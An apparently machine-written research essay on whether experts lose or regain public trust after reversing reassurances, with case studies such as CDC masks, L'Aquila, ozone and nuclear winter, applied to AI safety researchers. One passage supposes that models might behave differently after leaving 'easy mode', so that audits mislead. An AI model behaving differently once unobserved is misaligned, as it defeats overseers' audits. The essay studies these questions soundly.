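The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took back a reassurance much sooner. On 13 May 2021 it said that people fully vaccinated against COVID-19 could stop wearing masks in most places, including indoors. Shops couldn't easily tell who had been vaccinated, and many dropped their mask rules for everybody. On 27 July, with the more contagious Delta variant spreading, the CDC asked vaccinated people in areas with many infections to wear masks indoors again.

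One reason was an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, where about three-quarters of 469 known cases were among vaccinated people. The CDC published these figures three days after it changed its advice, so until then the public had to take its reasons largely on trust. The May advice may well have been right for the variants common at the time, in which case it was outdated by later events rather than mistaken from the start.

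Mask wearing fell steeply after May and rose again in August, but not to its spring level. Some of the rise probably came from fear of Delta and from local rules rather than from the CDC's advice. Trust in the CDC was already a problem. In NBC News polls, the share of Americans who trusted what it said about the virus fell from 69% in April 2020 to 44% in January 2022, but those dates span the whole pandemic and a change of president. Republicans lost far more trust than Democrats, and since both heard the same reversal, party loyalties must explain much of the difference.

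Cohen, Tal and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence of when trust in the CDC fell, in *Healthcare professionals’ trust in health authorities throughout COVID-19*. They cite a survey of 806 Americans whose trust in the CDC fell by 28% between March and July 2020, long before the May 2021 advice. For their own study, they collected 18,461 tweets about the CDC by doctors, nurses and other health workers, and used a language model to rate the trust expressed in each. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of its ratings for the CDC.

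Early in 2021 health workers' trust was almost back to its 2019 level. It was 0.27 standard deviations below that level in the quarter that included the May advice, and 0.34 below in the quarter of the reversal. It then recovered slightly, to 0.24 below, before falling to 0.79 below at the start of 2022. (The standard deviations refer to daily averages, not to differences between individuals.) The last drop followed the CDC's decision in late December to cut the isolation period for many infected people from ten days to five, which critics said was meant to please employers.

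The reversal therefore coincided with a further fall of only 0.07, compared with 0.23 when the CDC relaxed its mask advice and 0.55 around the time it relaxed the isolation rules. That pattern would make sense if health workers minded hasty reassurance more than a return to caution. But there was a lot of other news in each quarter, and the analysis doesn't isolate opinions about masks. Health workers on Twitter also aren't typical of the public.

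Illness and death can damage trust even when nobody has reversed any advice. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of 44,775 people in 40 countries to compare confidence before and after the pandemic began. It estimated that the odds of someone having confidence in the WHO fell by 46% for each standard deviation increase in the severity of a country's outbreak. The CDC could have lost trust over Delta in the same way, whatever it had said in May. Controlled experiments better isolate the effect of a changed position.

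### When reassurance ends in court

By early 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a laboratory technician with his own prediction method was warning of a large one. The head of Italy's civil protection agency called a meeting of experts there on 31 March, largely to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, which was scientifically unsound. When the reporter asked whether everyone should go and have a glass of wine, he agreed.

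Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Some bereaved families said their relatives would normally have gone outside after the first tremors that night, but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.

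The scientists had mostly said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out, yet they spent years defending themselves over an official's much stronger statement. Experts who saw this have good reason to avoid giving any all-clear, even a correct one. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany warned of a possible earthquake in response to a seismologists' report. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, and no large earthquake came.

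### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust usually grows slowly but a single mistake can destroy it instantly. He and his colleagues had asked people how each of 45 pieces of imaginary news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) re-analysed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, on a scale of seven points in either direction, while good news raised it by 3.07.

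Slovic's explanation is partly that an accident or a lie is a definite event, whereas nobody notices a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely. AI safety researchers whose reassurance was proving correct would have the same difficulty, because they could be right for five years without any event to point to as evidence.

But at 4.73 against 3.07, bad news was only about one and a half times as powerful as good news, a gap far too small to show that trust vanishes in an instant. Some good news also mattered a lot, and the most effective was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

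Nuclear power is an unusually unpopular industry, which may have exaggerated the difference. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) looked for conditions that would reduce it. In one experiment with the same kinds of news about drug companies, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. A specific good event at a nuclear plant raised trust by 0.83 points on a smaller rating scale, and a specific bad one lowered it by 1.55. But good and bad *policies*, which cover many events, had almost equal effects, at 1.69 and 1.68.

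People also interpret news in line with what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people's judgment of an industry after hearing news about it depended on both the news and their existing trust. Those who trusted nuclear managers gave them more credit for good news, and those who didn't found bad news more informative. Eiser had seen something similar after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He happened to have surveyed people's views of nuclear power shortly before it, and when he asked the same people again, they had turned only modestly against it.

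Trust can also recover faster than Slovic's argument suggests. In Eurobarometer surveys, trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, then rebounded sharply by 2002. If AI safety researchers gave a false reassurance, the trust they had beforehand would matter as much as the mistake. People who respected them might treat it as an exception, while those who already distrusted them would take it as proof that they were right to.

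### Does a miss cost more trust than a false alarm?

Slovic's list mixed many kinds of bad news, so we can't use it to answer this question. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, separated them using a scheme from perception research with four outcomes: false alarms, misses, correctly recognised dangers and correct all-clears. They expected trust in an authority to depend on how well it tells danger from safety (discrimination), how readily it treats doubtful signs as dangerous (caution), and how open it is.

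In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, 64 people read about eight events at a nuclear plant. The events covered four outcomes, each presented once with managers who told the public and once with managers who didn't. People then rated how each event would change their trust, from −3 to +3.

Caution made a large difference to trust. Whether or not managers were right, trust rose by an average of 0.37 when they treated a situation as dangerous and fell by about 0.95 when they treated it as safe. (The paper prints a fall of 1.96, but that doesn't fit its other averages.) Discrimination, meaning how well managers told dangerous situations from safe ones, made hardly any difference. Trust fell by 0.19 after correct judgements and 0.39 after incorrect ones, and the gap could have been due to chance. These averages imply that a false alarm left trust about 1.1 points higher than a *correct*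 all-clear did.

Openness also affected trust. Trust rose when managers told local people about a false alarm, and it rose more than when they handled a real danger just as openly. It fell by far the most when they concealed a miss. It fell much less when they admitted one, even though they had ignored a corroding tank until it leaked poison. On this evidence, a miss damages trust more than a false alarm does, but much of the damage comes from hiding it. British ministers had published the science on BSE but kept quiet about their growing doubts, which may be why so many people felt deceived by a government that the inquiry cleared of lying.

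People cared surprisingly little about accuracy, and the reason affects how far the result applies to AI. They may have suspected plant managers of playing down danger, in which case, by Morris's reasoning, even a false alarm would raise trust. Many people suspect independent AI researchers of exaggerating danger, so their false alarms might not have the same effect. But White and Eiser found much the same pattern with travel vaccinations and computer viruses, so suspicion of the nuclear industry can't be the whole explanation.

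A false alarm at the plant also cost the participants nothing, since the company paid for the shutdown. Eiser and White expected people to be less tolerant when police officers shoot an innocent person they have mistaken for a suicide bomber. People have long remembered the false alarm over Iraq, which fits that expectation. With AI, voters might forgive a needless restriction that only inconvenienced a few companies, but those companies and the officials who had imposed it probably wouldn't.

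The experiments tested one event at a time, so they can't show how people judge a source that warns for years, gives an all-clear and then warns again. They do suggest that a false all-clear would also reduce trust in the source's colleagues. In a follow-up study, a doctor who wrongly judged a situation safe lost a good deal of trust, and trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less. If people treat AI safety researchers the same way, Hubinger could lose credibility over an all-clear he had argued against.

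## Do people punish or credit experts who change their minds?

People usually punish experts who change their minds, but only mildly. In experiments, people who read that health authorities had changed their advice rated those authorities as less expert and less trustworthy, by at most about half a point on a seven-point scale. A convincing reason can remove the penalty. In one experiment, a president who dropped a threat after learning something new was more popular than one who had never made it. But these experiments test a single change of position, and AI safety researchers who declared alignment easy and then warned again would be changing position for the second time.

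### What a change of position costs

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues ran two online experiments in late 2020 (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, 2021). Participants read four short passages about COVID-19. Half the participants read about advice or findings that had changed, such as officials first advising against masks and later recommending them. The others read similar passages in which the advice had stayed the same.

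Among the 300 people in the first experiment, those who read about changes in advice rated public health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise. They also rated them 0.31 points lower for trustworthiness, but that difference could have been due to chance. The second experiment had 1,399 participants. Among those given no explanation of why advice changes, reading about the changes lowered both ratings by nearly 0.4 points and slightly reduced willingness to get vaccinated.

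The advice in these passages had become more cautious, as it would if AI safety researchers retracted a claim that alignment was easy. But there was no neutral comparison group, so part of the apparent penalty for changing advice may be a reward for consistency.

Gretton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rafkin and colleagues (2020) that comes closer to a false reassurance. Some participants saw examples of Donald Trump playing down the coronavirus, while others saw neutral statements. Everyone then read statements in which he acknowledged the danger. Those who had seen the earlier reassurance thought the government less credible and changed their estimates of deaths less when they saw the CDC's projections.

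The projections didn't come from Trump, so one person's reassurance apparently weakened someone else's warning. But Trump is an unusual messenger, and participants may have reacted to how much his early statements differed from their own view of the virus, rather than to the inconsistency.

### Does new information excuse it?

Political scientists have asked a similar question about leaders who go back on their word. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues told 2,226 Americans in 2014 about a president responding to one country's invasion of another. The president either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, and then either intervened or didn't. Some of those who read about a change of course were also told that the president had received new information supporting it and that military experts agreed. The table shows how many approved of how the president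 handled the situation.

| What the president said at first | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Would intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would intervene | Intervened | 53% | not tested |
| Would stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

A field that gave an all-clear and then warned again would be most like the president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then intervened. That president was 12 points less popular than one who had threatened to intervene all along. When there was new information, the gap was only two points, which could have been due to chance.

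The stand-down itself is more like dropping a threat. Compared with never having made the threat, the president lost 22 points by dropping it without a reason but gained 14 by citing new information. If people treat AI researchers the same way, they may approve of a stand-down that cites new evidence, and the researchers would get no hint of how much they might lose by reversing it later.

This reward may not be reliable, though. Levy and colleagues took the idea of testing new information from Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who found a smaller difference. In their experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, compared with 33% for one who had never made a threat, a gap that could be due to chance. So new information probably cancels most of the penalty for backing down, but it may not earn any extra credit.

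People also seem readier to assume a good reason for some changes than for others. Levy and colleagues asked participants who had been given no reason for the president's change of course whether they thought the president had received new information. Those who read about a broken promise to stay out were eight percentage points more likely to think so than those who read about an abandoned threat. Perhaps people assume that nobody goes from reassurance to action without learning something. Levy and colleagues suggest instead that people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now".

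The researchers running these experiments told participants about the new information, so participants had little reason to doubt it. AI safety researchers would have to persuade people that their evidence was new and that it mattered, while companies with products to sell argued the opposite. Researchers who ran a similar experiment concluded in Good Authority that Trump could avoid a backlash over an abandoned threat by posting a justification on Twitter, but said they hadn't tested what happens when Congress or the news media respond.

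A reason for changing one's mind should be harder to dispute if outsiders can check it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave such a reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where anyone with the training can check the proofs. Nobody has measured whether his audience trusts him more or less as a result. He was also revising a forecast about timing, which is easier to do gracefully than withdrawing an assurance that people were safe.

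### Does it help to have admitted doubt?

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 British adults in November 2020, before the public knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. Participants imagined hearing a government health official announce a new vaccine. In the confident version, the official said it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that the government *might* be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then learned that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

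Both announcements were too optimistic, since 40% is below even the bottom of the range. Trust in the official fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation more among people who had heard the confident version. Willingness to get vaccinated followed the same pattern. The two groups had trusted the official equally before the bad news, so admitting doubt had not reduced trust.

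Admitting doubt helped, which is encouraging for anyone planning a cautious all-clear, but trust still fell in both groups, by much more than the difference between them. Participants also found the contradictory research themselves rather than hearing a correction from the official. A researcher who announced a mistake first might lose less trust.

Batteux and colleagues cite related work on forecasts that turned out badly. People who read that a terrorist attack had occurred blamed intelligence forecasters less, and found them more credible, if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty. A study of geological forecasts found no such benefit.

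Experts may still be tempted to sound sure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that expressing uncertainty in numbers makes people less confident in the figure but doesn't make them distrust its source. But *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020), which reported five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could reduce trust in some contexts. Playing it down could raise support in the short term, although a later reversal might shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. A field that overstated good news could therefore gain support immediately and risk losing it only if the news proved wrong.

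Experts can also tell people beforehand that advice is likely to change. In their second experiment, Gretton and colleagues gave half the participants a 98-word message before the passages about COVID-19. It explained that scientific evidence improves over time, so officials who follow the best evidence will have to revise their recommendations. People who read this message rated the authorities about equally whether they then read about changed advice or steady advice.

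Among people who read about steady advice, the message slightly lowered the authorities' average rating for expertise, from 5.30 to 5.01. Researchers who gave an all-clear but warned that it might not last could likewise look slightly less competent for as long as it held. The message might also work less well coming from the officials themselves, since listeners could take it as an excuse made in advance.

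### Are converts more persuasive?

People who abandon their own side can seem unusually honest, because they risk losing friends, income and standing. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested this in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* with Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops and later came to support them. In 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three clips from one of his speeches. In the first, he only made the case for GM crops. In the second, he also listed his old beliefs and called them myths. In the third, which was longer, he also explained that he changed his mind when he realised that he accepted the science on climate change but not on GM crops.

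Hearing about Lynas's conversion made people rate his arguments as stronger, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not they were also told how he had changed his mind. It didn't make him noticeably more credible. Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion stories work by drawing attention to the arguments, not by showing that the speaker is honest. The credibility result conflicts with some older experiments, in which people trusted speakers more for breaking with their own organisation, and doesn't support the theoretical prediction that speaking against one's suspected bias improves one's reputation.

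However, the experiment isn't a strong test of that prediction, because 54% of the comparison group, who saw the plain argument, also said when asked that Lynas had changed his mind. The evidence about argument strength is also weak. Participants rated the arguments after giving their opinions of GM crops, and the ratings were partly based on whether each argument had made them feel confident about the crops. Some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked GM crops. Together, the reported results imply that the conversion clips shifted attitudes by only 0.08 to 0.13 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75.

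Lynas had moved from alarm to reassurance, as Garriga-Alonso has done on AI. Lyons and colleagues point out that a conversion in the other direction might have a different effect.

The best-known AI researchers to change their minds became more worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and for most of their careers they showed little public concern that it might escape human control. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away.

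Both men got enormous attention, and neither seemed to gain financially from his new position. But they might have got much the same attention if they had been worried all along, because they were already among the most famous scientists in their field and they spoke a few months after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. Their case therefore doesn't show that changing their minds made them more credible. They didn't convince Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside them and knew their reasons as well as anyone.

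### Admitting a mistake

Researchers who take back an all-clear would also have to discuss their own error. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 702 German speakers, on how people react to this. Participants read an invented interview with a psychologist about his earlier research on how groups work. In the second experiment, he said he now had doubts about his findings, said he had none, or didn't mention the matter. Participants rated him on a six-point scale.

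| What he said about his old findings | Expertise | Integrity and goodwill | Credibility of his future findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Nothing | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had no doubts | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |

The small differences between expressing doubt and saying nothing could have been due to chance. Denying any doubt was what damaged his reputation.

Promising to work differently had a clearer benefit. In another interview, a psychologist discussed reforms to make research more reliable, such as publishing data for others to check. People rated the credibility of his future findings at 4.31 if he promised to adopt them, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. In the first experiment, which combined the two topics, a researcher who admitted that his study had weaknesses but refused to reform scored 2.92. One who saw no weaknesses but promised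 reforms scored above 4.2, whether he promised a few or many.

So AI safety researchers would probably gain more from saying how they will judge models differently than from apologising. The stakes in these interviews were low, though, since nobody had been harmed by relying on a study of group size. Most participants in the second experiment were also students or graduates, who may be unusually comfortable with scientists who express doubt.

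Altenmüller and colleagues also describe a study in which a science blogger admitted overstating some research findings. Readers thought him more honest and well-meaning for admitting it, but less expert. Declaring alignment easy without enough evidence would be a similar mistake, so openly correcting it might reassure listeners who suspect the field's motives but further weaken the trust of those who doubt its competence.

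### Can contradictions discredit a whole field?

If people grew tired of contradictory claims about alignment, they might also stop listening to researchers who warn about something else, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks. Rothman, Nagler and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* (2021), an experiment with 2,716 people. Participants twice saw news stories and social media posts about health, either with or without contradictory claims. The third time, they all saw advertisements from real campaigns for unrelated healthy habits that scientists agree on.

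People who had seen the contradictions resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the habits. The researchers traced this to a general backlash against health recommendations and research. This is the best evidence that a public dispute can damage experts who had no part in it.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch's (2023) doctoral thesis, reports an experiment with 700 people in which contradictory messages increased confusion and backlash but only marginally reduced intentions to follow new health advice. In a separate survey of 700 people, those who said they had seen more contradictory information were more likely to intend to follow advice. Jesch concluded that contradictions often annoy and confuse people but have an inconsistent effect on what they intend to do.

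One possible reason is that most people have already heard plenty of contradictory advice, so a few more articles in an experiment may not add much. *Conflictive Uncertainty* cites a survey in which 72% of US adults reported medium to high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. People have heard far less about alignment, so a public reversal could affect them more.

People report larger effects when asked directly. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about the virus had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. But these people were already hesitant, and they may not know what caused their doubts. Of those who had become more sceptical, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and about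 61% said important information was missing, and neither complaint is about experts changing their minds.

It may be worse for experts to disagree than to change their advice together. In a survey about cancer prevention, people who thought experts currently disagreed were more likely to be confused by recommendations and fatalistic about the disease, but people who thought the advice had changed over time were not. The survey can't show whether the confusion or the impression of disagreement came first. Still, it suggests that AI safety researchers could do more damage if some reassured the public while others kept warning than if they all reassured the public together.

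### Returning to the original warning

When Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, listeners could suppose that they had learned something their old view had missed. Researchers who warned, gave an all-clear and then warned again would be returning to a view they had already given up. They would have to explain why they had stopped worrying and why those reasons were wrong. Dalrymple has also changed his mind twice, but he went from unconcern to alarm and then most of the way back.

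Citing new information is the excuse for changing one's mind with the best experimental support, but the field would probably have already used it to justify declaring alignment easy. The president in Levy and colleagues' experiment cited new information only once. People who had accepted that explanation once might see its next use as a habit, unless the new evidence was obviously stronger.

Admitting uncertainty when declaring alignment easy should also help researchers later, as it did for the official in Batteux and colleagues' experiment. Researchers who announced without caveats that alignment was solved couldn't get the same benefit by admitting uncertainty afterwards.

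Safety researchers would probably find it hardest to keep the advantage of having nothing to gain from changing their minds. Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn people, although he also said it was time to retire at 75. If safety researchers returned to their old warnings, they might be asking for their old grants and jobs back. The evidence on whether personal sacrifice makes a speaker more credible is also mixed, since it didn't clearly help Lynas.

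The experiments also compress the delay between a claim and its reversal. Batteux and colleagues asked participants to imagine a week passing between the announcement and the contradictory research, and note that after a real delay people may forget what they heard first. If several years passed between an all-clear and a reversal, many voters might not notice the contradiction, but officials who had cancelled a rule because of the all-clear would.

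Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show people the same new AI warning from an expert who had always warned, one who had only reassured, or one who had warned, reassured and warned again, and vary the reason given for each change of mind. They could measure how likely people thought the danger was, what precautions they would support, and how much they trusted the expert.

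## Have research fields that lowered their alarm won attention and money back?

Ozone research, tuberculosis control, malaria control and smallpox preparedness all won back attention and money, although three of them waited decades. Nuclear winter research has regained some funding from foundations but never the government interest it had in the 1980s. Visible damage usually brought a faster response than a warning alone, whatever those giving the warning had said before. But malaria went on killing people for some 30 years while rich countries gave it little attention.

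### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

The forecasts then swung widely. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that a National Academy of Sciences panel put eventual ozone loss at 16.5%, up from 7.5% in a 1976 report. Later Academy reports lowered the figure to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The fall came partly from lower emissions and partly from new measurements of the chemistry.

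Many people behaved as if the danger had passed, though nobody had announced that it had. The US government shelved its plans for further limits, and most other governments preferred to wait and learn more. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s.

In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had already fallen by more than a third. The Academy's panels had forecast a small loss over many decades.

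The forecasts had become less accurate even as the measurements behind them improved. Some climate researchers use the term *negative learning* for cases where new information makes scientists' beliefs less accurate, usually because the model they use to interpret it leaves something out. In the early 1980s, chemists were measuring individual reactions better every year, but their forecasts generally left out the reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that turned out to make the ozone hole possible. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) warns that science can mislead policymakers when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

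Alignment research could go wrong in the same way. If models behave differently once they leave what Leike calls "easy mode", better audits of today's models would make researchers more confident without making them right about later ones. They might then give the all-clear when the evidence for it looked stronger than ever.

Attention returned quickly after the discovery of the ozone hole. In 1986, American scientists went to Antarctica to investigate it, and DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

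Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Governments had already signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months before the British report of the hole, and CFC use was growing again, which raised forecasts of ozone loss. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet shown publicly that CFCs had caused the hole. They did so within weeks, and that proof had a clearer effect on later agreements, which replaced the protocol's 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

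Critics could still use the shifting forecasts. Five years after the treaty, Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) still pointed out that predictions had "fluctuated wildly". That was true. A 1985 assessment on the website of NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, acknowledged that predictions since 1974 had ranged from 3–5% to 15–20%. By 1992, though, anyone who called the scientists unreliable also had to explain the hole.

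### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued that a nuclear war could freeze much of the world. Sunlight would heat the black smoke from burning cities, making it rise above the rain clouds, where it could block the sun for months. In their main scenario, temperatures on land fell to about −20°C within a month.

Congress held hearings and made the Defense Department report on the danger, and several government agencies paid for research. But critics objected that the first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, and some thought Sagan was using the science to promote disarmament. Thompson and Schneider, who had worked on nuclear winter themselves, used a better model in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) and concluded that the most apocalyptic outcomes were very unlikely, though they still expected serious damage.

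Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, blame the loss of interest mainly on the end of the Cold War. They also mention impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science and politics, and remaining scientific uncertainty. But in the literature they reviewed, publications had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, while the Soviet Union still existed. The milder estimates and the politics may therefore have contributed more to the early decline than this ranking of causes suggests. From 1994 to 2006, research almost stopped, although nobody had disproved the basic idea.

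The best-known blow to the theory's credibility came after most of that decline. In January 1991, with Iraq threatening Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan said on television that smoke from burning wells could have effects like those of the Tambora eruption, which had caused crop failures in 1816. According to Discover (1992), he and Richard Turco, another of the 1983 group, feared that the smoke would disrupt the Asian monsoon. Iraqi troops set the wells on fire. Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record, but the monsoon didn't disappear. The smoke was paler than expected, and it mixed with water and mostly stayed low. Firefighters put out the last well in November.

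Turco told Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the Kuwait oil fires produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full nuclear war. This was a fair point about scale, but he had adapted his forecast for the fires from nuclear winter methods. He also complained that television drops all the conditions attached to a forecast, so a scientist gets "saddled with one prediction". The following summer, *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) described Sagan as "burned" by the fires, along with the king of Jordan, who had predicted that they would speed up global warming.

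Discover also questioned whether people should listen to the same kind of scientist about global warming. More than 150 governments signed the UN climate convention in June 1992, so they seem not to have held the Kuwait forecast against such scientists for long.

Nuclear winter research began to revive in 2007, without a disaster to prompt it. Several of the scientists from the 1980s used modern climate models to study a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found it could cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by a tenth. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the scientists had a new danger to describe, along with better evidence about the old one.

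The early work relied partly on US government science grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. The first large dedicated grant came ten years later, in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety, recommended $2,982,206 for a team led by Alan Robock and Brian Toon. Open Philanthropy (2020) added $3 million. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced at least another $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war. The institute credits the original warnings with persuading Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence of that, but a funder that believes it will not be put off by the old warnings.

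Government interest has only partly returned. In 2021 Congress ordered the study that became the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, listed the uncertainties at each step and called for more research. One crucial disagreement is over how high the smoke would rise. A 2018 study from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, used the same India–Pakistan scenario as university scientists but found no nuclear winter, largely because less smoke reached the upper atmosphere in its simulations.

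The argument about motives also continues. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, complains that weapons scientists ignore their own employers' interests while implying that university researchers are politically motivated. A UN panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since 1988.

### Malaria

Malaria experts lost credibility by promising too much. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate the disease, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. *Researchers’ perceptions of malaria eradication* recounts that President Eisenhower told Congress in 1957 to expect success within five years. The campaign eliminated malaria from many countries, but mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, donors tired of paying, and most of sub-Saharan Africa had never been included.

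Sources disagree on whether the WHO abandoned its malaria programme. *Global Fight against Malaria* says it officially did so in 1969, whereas *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* says governments "re-examined" the goal that year but never officially dropped it. An organisation can evidently stand down without clearly saying so.

Malaria soon came back in places where it had nearly disappeared. India had about 100,000 recorded cases in 1965 and more than six million in 1976. Drug-resistant malaria later spread through Africa, and by the 1990s the disease was killing perhaps a million people a year, most of them young children. But *The Global Health System* estimates that foreign donors gave only about $364 million for malaria control from 1975 to 1994, less than $20 million a year.

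Experts also stopped talking about eradication. Richard Feachem, who had run the world's largest malaria funder, said that for a couple of decades people did not use the word "in polite company" (Pambazuka News' *Africa*, 2010).

Money for malaria began to return around 2000, when the WHO and other agencies promoted cheaper goals, such as giving families insecticide-treated bed nets. Eradication became a goal again in October 2007, when Bill and Melinda Gates called for it at a meeting in Seattle. In his speech there, *Malaria Forum* (Gates, 2007), Bill Gates dealt with the field's bad record by raising it first. He suggested that the commitment to eradicate malaria could well be the most repeated failure in global health, and asked why anyone would want to make it again.

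It helped that Gates was funding the work. According to a 2008 article on the website of IDDO, a group that shares infectious disease data, the Gates Foundation had by then spent $1.2 billion on malaria. That is more than three times the estimated $364 million from foreign donors over those 20 years, although the foundation's total includes research and neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

The WHO's Margaret Chan immediately supported the Gateses' call to eradicate malaria, but her malaria chief argued that the call could do harm. In a speech (WHO, 2011), she recalled the "dismay" when she endorsed what she jokingly called "The Goal Whose Name Must not be Spoken". The WHO still has the goal of eradication but is now more careful about it. In 2016 Chan commissioned a group of advisers to study eradication, and in 2020 they supported a malaria-free world without setting a deadline.

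### Tuberculosis in New York

By the early 1970s, tuberculosis had been declining in the United States for decades, and drugs could cure it. In 1972 the federal government stopped giving states and cities money earmarked for tuberculosis. They could still spend general health grants on it, but most had more urgent needs. New York City, which nearly went bankrupt in 1975, also cut its own tuberculosis spending.

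The reassurance looked right at first. New York City's tuberculosis cases fell to a record low of 1,307 in 1978. Cases then began to rise, and the response was weak for about a decade, even though the city published the figures. The people falling ill were often homeless, in prison or infected with HIV, and few of them had much political influence.

Around 1990, tuberculosis strains that resisted the two main drugs began to spread in hospitals and prisons. They killed patients, inmates and a prison guard, and infected health workers. By 1991 about one in five tuberculosis patients in the city had such a strain. Newspapers and Congress took notice. The budget of the city's tuberculosis bureau rose from about $4 million in 1988 to more than $40 million in 1994. Cases peaked at 3,811 in 1992 and fell by about a fifth over the next two years.

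The city and federal health officials whose programmes had lost the money led the new campaign. There is little sign that anybody refused to believe them because their profession had once expected to beat the disease. They could point out that their methods had worked until governments stopped funding them. AI safety researchers could use that defence only if they had lowered their alarm because precautions were working, and if ending those precautions had brought the danger back. It wouldn't be available to researchers who had declared the precautions unnecessary.

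### Smallpox

The all-clear on smallpox was correct. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972, because the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease, and in 1980 the WHO declared smallpox eradicated. In the 1990s, a defector revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly turned the virus into a weapon. Donald Henderson, who had led the WHO's eradication campaign, became one of the best-known people to warn that terrorists might use the virus.

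Money came quickly after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. By the end of November, the US government had ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and offer the vaccine to about 500,000 health workers who might have to treat the first cases.

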